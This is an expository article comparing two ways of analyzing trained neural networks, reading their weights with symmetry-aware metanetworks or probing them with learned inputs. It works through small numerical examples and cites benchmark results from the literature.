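# Reading Weights or Querying with Inputs: Two Approaches to Analyzing Trained Neural Networks

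## Two ways to characterize a trained model

A neural network computes a function by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. A weight scales the signal from one neuron to the next, and a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its input. The parameters and the architecture, which specifies how the neurons are connected, completely determine the function. But nobody can tell by looking at a file of several thousand decimals which images a network learned from or how often it will mislabel a new one.

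Weight space learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to predict such facts automatically, using trained networks as data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) describes a key shift that came when researchers began to learn from the growing collections of trained models. Some methods process a network's parameters directly, while others run the network on chosen inputs and analyze its responses. Researchers disagree about which approach to prefer, and the choice depends largely on the property they want to predict.

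### The prediction task

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, treat the task as supervised learning in which each example is itself a model. The learner receives models f₁, …, fₙ with known labels y₁, …, yₙ and must predict the label of a model outside the collection. The label might be the dataset the model was trained on, its accuracy on new data, or, for a network that stores a picture, what the picture shows. Such a collection is called a model zoo. The network under analysis is the target model, written f_θ, where θ stands for all its parameters.

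In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained roughly 30,000 small image classifiers on the same task and measured the test accuracy of each. They then fitted predictors of that accuracy on half of the classifiers and checked the predictions on the other half.

Anyone with labelled test data can measure a model's accuracy directly instead of using these methods. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that scoring a model on held-out examples would be a very strong baseline. They were mainly interested in what they could learn about training from the weights, and they consider the saved computation a minor advantage. Kahana and colleagues have a more practical reason, since the right test data may be unavailable or unknown.

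That situation is common on Hugging Face, a website that hosts public models. Uploaders document their models on pages called model cards, which describe what a model is and how it was trained. Horwitz and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that over 60% of models have no card, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67.04% have one. Both figures cannot be right for the same set of models and the same definition of a card. The disagreement matters less because many cards contain very little information. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of models have a reported accuracy, and *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), which manually inspected 500 models, found no insight into the training process for about 80% of them.

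### Reading and querying

Weight reading predicts the property from θ itself. The predictor is often a metanetwork, a neural network whose input is the parameters of another neural network:

ŷ = M(θ)

Here ŷ is the predicted label and M the metanetwork. The target model never has to run.

Input probing predicts the property from what the target model does. The analyst picks k inputs p₁, …, p_k, called probes, runs the target model on each, and passes the collected responses to a classifier C:

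ŷ = C(f_θ(p₁), f_θ(p₂), …, f_θ(p_k))

The probes can be fixed in advance, or training can adjust them along with C so that the responses tell models apart more sharply. Every target model gets the same probes, and θ stays frozen throughout. (Elsewhere in machine learning a "probe" is a small linear classifier that researchers fit to a network's internal values. That is a different tool.)

Kahana and colleagues compare the two approaches to static and dynamic analysis of software. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program on chosen inputs and studies the outputs. They observe that dynamic methods often do better on software, and take this as a reason to think that researchers have neglected probing for neural networks. The comparison describes the two approaches well, but it is only suggestive evidence for that conclusion, since compiled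 code and weight matrices are hard to read for different reasons. It also makes clear that the approaches differ in the evidence they use, since an analyst who has the parameters and architecture can always run the model as well.

*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) calls weight reading "mechanistic" and input probing "functionalist", while Han and colleagues use "model-based" and "model-free". "Mechanistic" can be confused with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. A method is mechanistic in Herrmann's sense if it takes weights as input, even if it explains nothing.

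*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of probing. Output-only probing records only the model's final outputs. Hidden-activation probing also records the value of every neuron in the layers between input and output, so it needs access to the inside of the model.

### Swapping two neurons

Weight reading has a difficulty that output-only probing escapes, and a very small network is enough to show it. Take one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight, adds its bias, and replaces a negative result by zero (the ReLU function, a common choice). The output multiplies the two results by the outgoing weights, sums them and adds a bias of its own. With some arbitrary numbers filled in:

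y = 3·max(0, 2x + 1) + 5·max(0, −x + 4) − 2

Now swap the two hidden neurons, moving each one's connections along with it.

| | Incoming weights | Hidden biases | Outgoing weights | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 1, 4 | 3, 5 | −2 |
| Swapped | −1, 2 | 4, 1 | 5, 3 | −2 |

The swap changes the parameters from (2, −1, 1, 4, 3, 5, −2) to (−1, 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, −2), so six of the seven entries differ. For x = 2, the original hidden neurons give 5 and 2, so the output is 3·5 + 5·2 − 2 = 23. In the swapped network they give 2 and 5, and the output is 5·2 + 3·5 − 2 = 23. The outputs match for every x because the swap only changes the order in which the network adds two terms. If the outgoing weights stayed at 3 and 5 while the rest swapped, the output at x = 2 would be 3·2 + 5·5 − 2 = 29, and the network would compute a different function.

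This is permutation symmetry. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and write it with matrices. Let W₁ and b₁ hold the incoming weights and hidden biases, W₂ the outgoing weights, and let P be a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that reorders a list. The replacement

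W₁ → PᵀW₁,  b₁ → Pᵀb₁,  W₂ → W₂P

leaves the function alone, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the two reorderings cancel (PPᵀ is the identity). A hidden layer of d neurons has d! orderings, and the counts multiply across layers. Even a modest network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons has 32! × 32! of them, about 7 × 10⁷⁰, all computing the same thing.

A standard network that takes the seven numbers in order is not built to treat the two lists alike. It would have to learn that they are equivalent from examples, and there are far too many orderings for the examples to cover. Researchers are therefore interested in predictors that respect the symmetry by construction. Two definitions matter for these predictors.

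A map is invariant if reordering the neurons leaves its result unchanged. The sum of the hidden biases is invariant, because 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 both equal 5. The first entry of the list is not invariant, because it is 2 in one case and −1 in the other. A map is equivariant if reordering the neurons reorders its result in the same way. For example, multiplying each hidden neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives (6, −5) for the original network and (−5, 6) for the swapped one. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) writes invariance as Ψ(ρ(g)v) = Ψ(v) and equivariance as Ψ(ρ(g)v) = ρ(g)Ψ(v), where Ψ is the map and ρ(g) applies a reordering g to the parameters v. A prediction of accuracy should be invariant. A method that returns one value per connection, such as whether it could be deleted, should be equivariant.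 Equivariant metanetworks start with equivariant layers and add an invariant step at the end when the task needs a single answer.

Output-only probing is automatically invariant to the order of the hidden units, since both networks output 23 for the probe x = 2. Hidden-activation probing is not, because it records (5, 2) for one network and (2, 5) for the other, so it must still account for the order.

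### Properties of the function and properties of the parameters

Rescaling some of the parameters can also leave the function unchanged. In the example above, doubling the first neuron's incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight turns the term 3·max(0, 2x + 1) into 1.5·max(0, 4x + 2), which has the same value for every x. Tran, Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, describe the parameters as a proxy for the function, since different settings may behave identically.

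The norm of the parameters, the square root of the sum of their squares, does change, from √60 (about 7.75) to √68.25 (about 8.26). The norm is therefore a parameter-level property, meaning that it can differ between two models that compute the same function. Test accuracy is a function-level property because, once the test data are chosen, it depends only on the input-output function. The norm stays at √60 when the neurons are swapped, so an invariant quantity need not be function-level. For that reason, Dayan and colleagues keep these categories apart. They count accuracy and the class of an encoded image as function-level, and the weight norm and the curvature of the loss (how sharply a model's error curves as its parameters change) as parameter-level.

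Herrmann and colleagues point out that a probing method that uses only outputs cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function with different algorithms. Sarangi and colleagues confine their theory to function-level properties.

The training dataset is one of the most useful labels in practice, but it fits neither category neatly because it is a fact about a model's history. In principle, two different datasets could produce the same function or even the same parameters, so any method that predicts the dataset relies on the traces that training usually leaves.

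### The common test sets

Four small model zoos recur in this literature, two made of stored images and two of image classifiers.

The images are stored as implicit neural representations (INRs). An INR is a small network trained to return the color of one image at given pixel coordinates, so the network itself stores the image. Navon and colleagues fitted one INR to each picture in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Each network takes two coordinates and returns one shade of gray. It has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, with a sine function in place of ReLU, and 1,185 parameters in total. For each dataset, there are 55,000 networks for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, each labeled with one of ten digits or types of garment. Every network started from its own random seed, so neuron 7 in one has no particular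 relation to neuron 7 in another.

Classifying these pictures doesn't require weight space learning, since one could run the INR at every pixel and give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier. The datasets are useful as a controlled exercise, but not quite a neutral one, because probing an INR amounts to sampling the image. Each probe is a position in the picture, and the response is the shade at that position.

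CIFAR10-GS comes from the collection of Unterthiner and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes, and GS stands for grayscale. All the networks have the same layout, with three convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) and 4,970 parameters. The researchers randomly varied the learning rate, the starting values, the fraction of the training images used and several other training settings. They discarded runs that failed numerically and kept 29,999 models. The label is test accuracy, which is at most 56% and, for many of the models, near 10%, the level of guessing. Unterthiner and colleagues saw no overfitting in these networks, so a predictor mostly has to tell well-trained models from badly trained ones. Papers often describe this task as predicting generalization, meaning how well a model carries over to new data, which somewhat overstates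 what the task requires.

CIFAR10 Wild Park is a collection of small convolutional networks with different architectures. To build it, Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, trained 2,800 networks on CIFAR-10 and saved 117,241 snapshots during training. The networks differ in depth, filter size, activation function and which layers have shortcuts between them, so a metanetwork built for one fixed architecture cannot process the collection. Snapshots from the same training run never appear in both the training and test splits, so a predictor cannot score well by recognizing near-duplicates.

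For the INR sets, the measure is accuracy, the share of test networks whose class is predicted correctly. For the two classifier sets, it is Kendall's τ, which compares the predicted ranking of the models with the true one. Leaving ties aside, τ is the number of pairs of models ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if four models have true accuracies of 30, 40, 50 and 55% and predicted accuracies of 35, 38, 52 and 49%, only the last two are in the wrong order relative to each other. Five of the six pairs are therefore right, and τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, a random ordering gives about 0, and a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order. Because τ depends only on the order of the predictions, a predictor that overstates every accuracy by ten points can still score 1.

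## The case for reading the weights

Querying a network shows its responses to only a handful of inputs, but its parameters and architecture also determine its responses to inputs that no analyst would think to try. The case for reading the weights starts from the idea that a good enough reader should be able to work out those responses too.

Weight reading also needs no inputs. Unterthiner and colleagues note that earlier work used a network's margins to predict how well it generalizes. Margins measure how far each training example lies from the boundary between classes at each hidden layer. Computing them requires a pass over all the training data and a computationally intensive approximation that may be inaccurate. Fitting a weight reader requires labeled models, but once fitted, it needs only a new model's parameters.

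Reading the weights can also point to a particular part of the network. Unterthiner and colleagues fitted accuracy predictors to one layer at a time and scored them by R², the share of the variation in true accuracy that the predictions account for (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). On CIFAR10-GS, a predictor using only the 170 parameters of the last layer scored 0.969, while one using all 4,970 scored 0.970. They then inspected the parameters by hand and found that, among networks trained with two common optimizers, Adam and RMSProp, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in the networks that performed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. Test accuracy alone would have shown only that the near-chance networks performed badly. The researchers offer the pattern as a hypothesis to follow up, not as an explanation.

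The practical difficulty is permutation symmetry, and the methods differ mainly in what they do about it.

### Summarizing each layer

The simplest solution is to keep only quantities that don't depend on order. Unterthiner and colleagues computed seven numbers separately for the weights and biases of each layer: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles. Four layers give 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers. Later papers call this method StatNN. With gradient-boosted decision trees as the predictor, the 56 numbers gave an R² of 0.984, better than the full list of parameters. The researchers suggest this is because their predictors could not learn to sort, which is necessary for computing quartiles, and because a shorter input needs fewer examples.

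Such statistics seem to carry information beyond the training recipe, since a predictor given the seven training settings directly reached only 0.934. Some of this information carries over between datasets. A predictor fitted to MNIST classifiers ranked the CIFAR10-GS classifiers with a Kendall's τ of 0.80 without any adjustment, although the worst pairing of datasets gave only 0.60.

Layer statistics are invariant to reordering the hidden neurons, but they discard information about how the neurons are connected. In the two-neuron example, swapping the hidden neurons without their outgoing weights produced a different function. Each layer still contains the same numbers, so its statistics are unchanged, and a predictor that uses only these statistics cannot distinguish the two networks.

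### Training on permuted copies

Flattening the parameters into one long list preserves the connections between neurons but makes the order of the neurons matter. Unterthiner and colleagues tested how much their predictor depended on that order. Permuting parameters within the convolutional layers changed the predicted accuracy by less than 0.05 on average, and permuting them within the last layer changed it by 0.06. This suggests that the predictor had learned on its own to be somewhat insensitive to order. But a change of five percentage points is large in a collection whose best network reaches 56% accuracy.

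One remedy is to add reordered copies of each network to the training data, with the same label as the original. Another is alignment, which reorders the neurons of different networks so that they correspond as closely as possible before the predictor reads them. Han and colleagues describe an extension that blends the parameters of two aligned models to make a new training example.

*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) extends a comparison by Navon and colleagues that uses small networks fitted to curves of the form a·sin(bx). Each method learns to encode these networks without labels, and a linear model then predicts a and b from the encoding. An ordinary network on flattened weights had a mean squared error of 7.39. Training on permuted copies reduced the error to 5.65, and alignment reduced it to 4.47. The equivariant layers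 of Navon and colleagues, which build in the permutation symmetry, reduced it much further, to 1.39.

### Equivariant layers

The hidden biases of the example network, 1 and 4, are enough to show how a layer can have the symmetry built in. An unrestricted linear layer that turns two numbers into two numbers has four coefficients. If it must be equivariant, only two remain free, because each output has to take the form

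new bᵢ = α·bᵢ + β·(b₁ + b₂)

With α = 2 and β = 1, the biases (1, 4) become (7, 13), and the swapped biases (4, 1) become (13, 7). The formula has two coefficients for any number of neurons, while an unrestricted layer on 32 biases would have 1,024. Training therefore has far fewer coefficients to fit and needs no examples to teach the symmetry.

Weight matrices are harder because their rows and columns follow the neuron orders of two different layers. Navon and colleagues worked out every linear layer that respects the symmetry of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, and showed that three operations are enough to build them all: pooling (summing or averaging over neurons), broadcasting (copying one value to many positions) and ordinary dense layers. In a deep network, the new value of a middle weight matrix combines the matrix itself, its two neighbors, a single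 sum from each matrix further away, and separate terms for the first and last matrices. The first and last need separate terms because the order of a network's inputs and outputs matters. Navon and colleagues stack these layers, with a nonlinear function between them and an invariant step at the end, to make a metanetwork called a DWSNet.

Allan Zhou and colleagues developed neural functional networks in the same year. One version treats only hidden neurons as interchangeable, and Dayan and colleagues treat it as the same model as a DWSNet because both permit the same layers. The other version also treats input and output neurons as interchangeable, so it needs added labels to tell them apart.

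However, this approach requires someone to derive the layers for each kind of architecture. Lim and colleagues could not run either design on their own collections, whose networks varied in size and included normalization layers and attention.

### A graph metanetwork, step by step

Graph metanetworks avoid the derivation by turning the target model into a graph. A graph neural network, which is a network designed to process nodes and the edges between them, already ignores the order in which the nodes are listed. The construction below follows Kofinas and colleagues, in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*. It uses the same small network as before:

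y = 3·max(0, 2x + 1) + 5·max(0, −x + 4) − 2

Each neuron becomes a node, with its bias as the node's feature. The input has no bias, so its node starts at 0. The two hidden nodes start at 1 and 4, and the output node starts at −2. Each weight becomes the feature of an edge. The edges from the input to the hidden nodes have features 2 and −1, and the edges from the hidden nodes to the output have features 3 and 5.

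Next comes a round of message passing, in which every node collects a message from each neighbor and updates its own feature. Writing v for node features, e for edge features and m_ij for the message from node j to node i, a round is

m_ij = φ_scale(e_ij) · φ_m(v_i, v_j) + φ_shift(e_ij)

v_i ← φ_v(v_i, Σ_j m_ij)

e_ij ← φ_e(v_i, e_ij, v_j)

Training determines the φ functions, which are small neural networks. To keep the arithmetic short, we can define a message as the edge's weight times the sending node's feature. Each node adds its messages to its own feature, and each edge adds the old features of its two ends. Messages travel in both directions, so later layers can influence earlier ones.

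| Node | Start | Messages | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 2 and −4 | −2 |
| Hidden 1 | 1 | 0 and −6 | −5 |
| Hidden 2 | 4 | 0 and −10 | −6 |
| Output | −2 | 3 and 20 | 21 |

The edge features change from 2, −1, 3 and 5 to 3, 3, 2 and 7.

Pooling then reduces the graph to a fixed number of values. The average node feature is 2 and the average edge feature is 3.75. A final predictor estimates accuracy from these two values. With learned weights of 0.1 and 0.08, for example, it would predict an accuracy of 0.1·2 + 0.08·3.75 = 0.5.

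The properly swapped network gives the same features in a different order, so the averages and the prediction of 0.5 don't change. In the half-swapped network, which has the same layer statistics as the original, the nodes end at −2, −2, −9 and 15. Their average is 0.5, the edges still average 3.75, and the prediction drops to 0.35. Even one round of very crude message passing therefore detects the change in wiring.

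Real graph metanetworks keep a feature vector at each node and run several rounds, each carrying information one layer further. Kofinas and colleagues also attach a learned label to every node. Neurons in the same hidden layer share a label, which preserves the symmetry, while each input and output has its own.

Lim and colleagues put the biases on edges as well, connecting an extra bias node in each layer to that layer's neurons so that biases in the same layer can influence one another within a single round. For convolutions, both papers use one node per channel (one of the parallel images that a convolutional layer produces). A graph of every individual computation would be wasteful, since a convolution applies the same weights at many positions. In one of Lim and colleagues' examples, such a graph needs 16 edges even for a filter with four weights applied to a 4 × 4 image. Their version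 has one edge per parameter. Shortcuts between layers become extra edges with weight 1. One metanetwork can process models of different depths, widths and types.

### Running the target inside the metanetwork

Message passing closely resembles the target model's forward pass, which supports the most ambitious claim for weight reading. Suppose the metanetwork stores the number 2 and places it on the input node. In the first round, each hidden node multiplies 2 by the weight on its edge, adds its bias and applies ReLU, which gives 5 and 2. In the second round, the output node combines these values into 23, so the metanetwork has computed the target's response to x = 2 from the parameters alone.

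Navon and colleagues proved that DWSNets can approximate this forward pass for MLPs. Lim and colleagues extended the result to any feedforward network (one without loops), provided the metanetwork receives the full graph of computations. They expect a similar result for their compact graphs of convolutional networks but leave the proof to future work. Kofinas and colleagues also designed their messages with the forward pass in mind, including the term φ_scale(e_ij) · φ_m(v_i, v_j) so that the metanetwork can easily multiply a weight by an incoming value.

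For the architectures these proofs cover, weight reading can therefore do, in principle, whatever output-only probing does. A metanetwork can store the probes p₁, …, p_k among its own parameters, simulate the target's responses and apply the same classifier to them. The simulation also produces the target's hidden values. Dayan and colleagues mention a related graph metanetwork that can also simulate backpropagation, which computes how a model's error changes with each weight, information that a list of the target's outputs doesn't directly contain.

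### What the designs can represent

Until 2026, results of this kind dealt with individual designs. Dayan and colleagues then proved a set of theorems for metanetworks that read MLPs of a fixed architecture. They first showed that DWSNets, both kinds of neural functional network and the two graph metanetworks can approximate exactly the same maps. To prove this, they ordered the designs in a cycle and showed that each can imitate the layers of the one before it. The Neural Functional Transformer cannot approximate all of these maps in general, but it can when all the biases within each hidden layer are different.

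For function-level properties the answer is as good as one could hope. Take any property Ψ that varies continuously with the function f_θ, any bounded and closed set K of parameter settings, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there is a metanetwork M such that

|Ψ(f_θ) − M(θ)| < ε for every θ in K

The proof relies on a metanetwork's ability to simulate a target model's forward pass. If two target models compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input, and a metanetwork that simulates the forward pass on that input can distinguish them. By an approximation theorem from earlier work, these metanetworks can approximate any continuous property that has the same value for any two models they cannot distinguish.

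The theorem is about smooth properties, and test accuracy, the standard example, isn't quite smooth. On a finite test set, it jumps whenever a tiny change in the outputs flips a predicted class. The average loss on the same data does change smoothly. The difference probably matters little in practice.

Graph metanetworks that pass messages between neurons cannot compute some permutation-invariant properties of the parameters. For example, suppose two neighboring hidden layers have four neurons each, and every neuron is joined to exactly two in the other layer by weights of 1. The connections can form one ring of eight neurons or two separate rings of four. If all the biases are equal, and all the other weights are too, every neuron in a layer has the same feature and receives the same messages in both networks, however many rounds pass. The metanetwork therefore cannot distinguish them, even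 though the weight matrix between the layers has rank 3 (three independent rows) in the first network and rank 2 in the second. Dayan and colleagues use a pair with differing ranks to prove the limitation. The two ring networks compute the same function, because otherwise a metanetwork could distinguish them by simulating a forward pass.

If no two neurons in a hidden layer have the same bias, a metanetwork can remove the obstacle by sorting them by bias. Both versions of the example network then become the same list, with the neuron of bias 1 first, and an ordinary neural network can approximate any continuous function of that list. The theorem therefore covers every continuous permutation-invariant property on a closed, bounded set of parameters without ties. The no-ties condition lets the guarantee hold for all such properties, but many simple ones don't need it. Computing the weight norm,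 for example, only requires squaring and adding.

Dayan and colleagues argue that ties between biases, which would violate the condition, have probability zero under random initialization. This is less reassuring for collections like that of Unterthiner and colleagues, where every bias started at zero and only training could make them differ. Dayan and colleagues also checked 60,000 image networks trained on MNIST and found that essentially all had distinct biases at full precision. Rounding the biases to 16 bits left 98% of the networks without ties, 12 bits left 73%, and 8 bits left fewer than 1%. Sorting neurons by the size of their incoming weights also works, and accepting either ordering raised the share at 8 bits to about 80%. Heavily compressed models may still fall outside the guarantee.

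### Learning it from a few thousand models

All of these theorems show that a suitable metanetwork exists. They don't establish how large it must be, how many labeled models are needed to find it, or whether training will find it. Dayan and colleagues leave optimization and generalization to future work.

This gap is serious because a method's ability to represent a property has not reliably predicted how well it performs. Given enough units, an ordinary neural network on flattened weights can also approximate any continuous function of the parameters, but it had the largest error on the sine curves. Layer statistics cannot represent most properties, yet they predicted accuracy better than flattened weights did. DWSNets and the graph metanetwork of Lim and colleagues are equally expressive, but their errors on the sine curves were 1.39 and 1.13.

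The better argument for symmetry-aware designs is that they need fewer examples, and some evidence supports it. Lim and colleagues trained metanetworks to predict the accuracy of several types of image classifier, first on 15,000 models and then on a tenth of them. With 1,500 models, the graph metanetwork had a τ of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for a convolutional network on flattened weights and 0.29 for a method that treated the parameters as an unordered set. That last method respects the permutation symmetry, but it also ignores many reorderings that do change the function.

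Results on larger target models are more mixed. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) trained 8,000 versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and repeated their experiments with a tenth of the training set, fewer than 800 models. They compared a graph metanetwork with layer statistics, a handful of averages and quartiles. For predicting accuracy, the smaller training set lowered the graph metanetwork's τ from 0.90 to 0.74 and that of layer statistics from 0.84 to 0.68. For predicting how well the classifiers cope with corrupted images, the two methods were nearly level with the full training set, but with the smaller one layer statistics scored 0.85 and the graph metanetwork 0.81.

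Kalogeropoulos and colleagues propose a compromise, a metanetwork that passes messages between individual neurons for a round or so, then merges each layer into a single node and continues on the much smaller graph. Merging everything at the start gives something close to StatNN, and never merging gives an ordinary graph metanetwork. With a tenth of the data, versions of this design scored 0.84 to 0.86 for accuracy. In another test, the property to predict was an estimated upper limit on how strongly a change in the input can affect the output, which the researchers computed layer by layer and block by block. A version with three levels matched the ordinary graph metanetwork using a fifth of the training models. That task favors the design because the label has the same layered structure as the metanetwork. Still, the result suggests that the fit between a design and a property can matter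 more than what the design could represent with unlimited data.

We don't know whether trained metanetworks ever learn to run their targets internally. The proofs show that parameter settings that would do this exist, and a good score on a prediction task doesn't show which computation produced it. Kofinas and colleagues don't rely on metanetworks learning to do this. Their method can optionally run the target model on a set of learned inputs and attach the resulting values to the nodes of the graph, which gives the metanetwork information it could in theory compute itself.

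## The case for querying with inputs

Dayan and colleagues proved that metanetworks can predict function-level properties, using the fact that a metanetwork can imitate the target model's forward pass. But anyone who has the target model can simply run it to see how it responds to an input, which is easier and gives an exact answer without training another network. Researchers who favor input probing care about what a model does rather than which parameters make it do so.

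Running the model also removes the symmetry problem, as *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) notes for networks that choose an agent's actions. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the outputs the same, so a method that uses only outputs handles every symmetry, including undiscovered ones. By contrast, Sarangi and colleagues cite separate weight-reading designs for permutations and for changes of scale or sign.

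The size of the target model doesn't affect the size of its description either. With 128 probes and ten output classes, the classifier C receives 1,280 numbers whether the target has five thousand parameters or five billion, although the larger model takes more compute to run. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) notes that the same procedure works on any neural network without modification. But because probing ignores the parameters, it cannot make predictions about a particular layer or weight, as Kahana and colleagues point out. It therefore doesn't help with editing a network or generating a new one.

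### From policy fingerprints to model analysis

Much of the method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy, here a neural network, takes the agent's current situation, or state, and outputs an action. The policy's return is the total reward it collects over an episode. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) wanted a single evaluator network that could estimate the return of any policy, even one that had never been run. They saw two drawbacks in giving the evaluator a flattened list of the policy's parameters: the list can be very long, and it loses information about how the layers depend on one another.

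One method feeds every policy the same small set of artificial states and uses its actions in those states as a description of the policy, called a fingerprint. The states start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the weights of the network that evaluates the policies.

A fingerprint adds nothing to reading the parameters directly when the policy has no hidden layers. A linear policy with parameters θ responds to a state s with θᵀs, a sum of its parameters weighted by the entries of s. The first layer of an ordinary network that reads the flattened parameters also computes weighted sums of them, so probing the policy in n states is equivalent to having n units in that layer.

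Harb and colleagues compared flattened parameters with probing states on CartPole, a simulated cart that moves left or right to balance a pole. They trained the evaluator only on random policies with an average return of at most 30 out of a possible 100. They then repeatedly adjusted the parameters of five new policies to raise the predicted return. With linear policies, both methods reached returns of about 70, as the equivalence suggests. With policies that had a hidden layer of 30 neurons, flattened parameters failed, while 20 probing states brought all five policies close to the best possible return.

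Those policies had only about 200 parameters, so the length of the list was probably not the main obstacle. Permutation symmetry is a more likely explanation, although the experiment doesn't isolate it. The experiment also measures how well the evaluator guides improvement, which is related to its prediction accuracy but not the same.

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States*, applied fingerprints to policies with about 70,000 parameters, usually with 200 probing states. They compare the evaluator to a teacher who learns both which questions to ask students and how to grade the answers. Because the evaluator uses only the policies' outputs, the policies don't need to have the same architecture. In Swimmer, where a simulated worm has to move forward, an evaluator trained on deep networks guided a linear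 policy to a return of 345, compared with 360 for the best deep network in the evaluator's training data.

Sometimes very few probing states were enough. In Swimmer, the researchers recorded what a near-optimal policy did in three learned states and trained a new policy to copy only those three actions. The new policy achieved a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. This result depends on how simple the task is as well as on the quality of the probing states. In Walker, a harder task, the method needed at least 50 probing states to achieve a return above 2,000, whereas five were enough for 2,790 in Hopper.

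Faccio and colleagues also tried the method outside reinforcement learning, on classifiers of handwritten digits. The evaluator learned to predict a classifier's loss from its responses to the probes, which gradually changed from noise into shapes that resemble digits. In one experiment, they trained the evaluator on random networks that were at most 12% accurate. They then used its predictions to produce a classifier with about 65% accuracy, so the evaluator had evidently learned something about digit classification from those networks.

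Two groups in computer vision had already developed very similar methods. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, learned query images that reveal how a hidden classifier was built and trained. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, learned images that help detect backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model. Herrmann and colleagues later adapted policy fingerprints to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and compared the fingerprints with weight readers as a general way to represent a trained model. They also tried probes that depend on the model's earlier answers.

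### How training adjusts the probes

The basic method has two sets of numbers to learn, the probes p₁, …, p_k and the parameters of C, in

ŷ = C(f_θ(p₁), f_θ(p₂), …, f_θ(p_k))

Training lowers a loss that measures how far ŷ is from the true label y. Kahana and colleagues use cross-entropy when the label is a class and squared error when it is a number. Adjusting C is ordinary supervised learning. Adjusting a probe requires computing how a small change in the probe would change the target model's output and therefore the prediction.

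For example, suppose we have one probe and two target models. The first model, labeled 0.4, is the two-neuron network from the earlier examples. The second, labeled 0.6, is the half-swapped version of that network, which keeps the outgoing weights in place. The probe starts at p = 1.

| | Response at p = 1 | Slope at p = 1 | Response at p = 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 1 | 23 | 0.4 |
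| Half-swapped | 22 | 7 | 29 | 0.6 |

At p = 1 the two responses are identical, so no classifier can tell the models apart. The best it can do is predict 0.5 for both, for example with C(r) = 0.05r − 0.6, where r is the response. But the slopes differ, and with squared error the gradient for the probe is

∂L/∂p = Σ 2(ŷ − y) · C′(f_θ(p)) · f_θ′(p)

where the sum runs over the target models. The original network contributes 2 · 0.1 · 0.05 · 1 = 0.01 and the half-swapped one 2 · (−0.1) · 0.05 · 7 = −0.07, which gives −0.06 in total. The negative sign means that a larger p lowers the loss, so training moves the probe to the right and the responses separate. If the probe reaches p = 2, the responses are 23 and 29, and C(r) = (r − 11)/30 predicts both labels exactly. The target models only supply the slopes f_θ′(p) that carry the gradient back to the probe.

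C receives only the responses, in a fixed order, and not θ or the probes. For an MNIST INR, 128 probes give 128 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 classifier gives ten numbers per probe. In Kahana and colleagues' experiments, C is an ordinary six-layer network with 256 units per hidden layer.

Adjusting the probes this freely risks overfitting. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so 128 probes contain 393,216 adjustable numbers, while the networks in CIFAR10 Wild Park come from only 2,800 training runs. Training can therefore produce probes that separate the models in the training set by coincidence. Kahana and colleagues suspected overfitting because the freely optimized probes resembled fine-grained adversarial noise and worked about as well as random synthetic inputs.

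### ProbeGen

Kahana and colleagues designed Deep Linear Probe Generators, or ProbeGen, to reduce this overfitting. ProbeGen doesn't adjust the numbers in each probe directly. Every probe has its own latent code z_i, a list of 32 learned numbers, and one generator network G turns each code into a probe:

p_i = G(z_i)

Training adjusts the codes, the generator G and C together, using gradients that pass through the target models as before. When G changes to produce a pattern that helps one probe, all the other probes can change too. Once training ends, the probes are fixed and G is no longer needed.

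G has several layers but no activation functions between them. An activation function such as ReLU is what lets a deep network compute more than a linear function, and without one the layers collapse into a single matrix:

G(z) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁z = Wz

Each image probe is therefore a weighted mixture of the same 32 images, plus a constant image if there are bias terms. The code supplies the weights. Because they share these images, the 128 probes cannot all be unrelated patterns.

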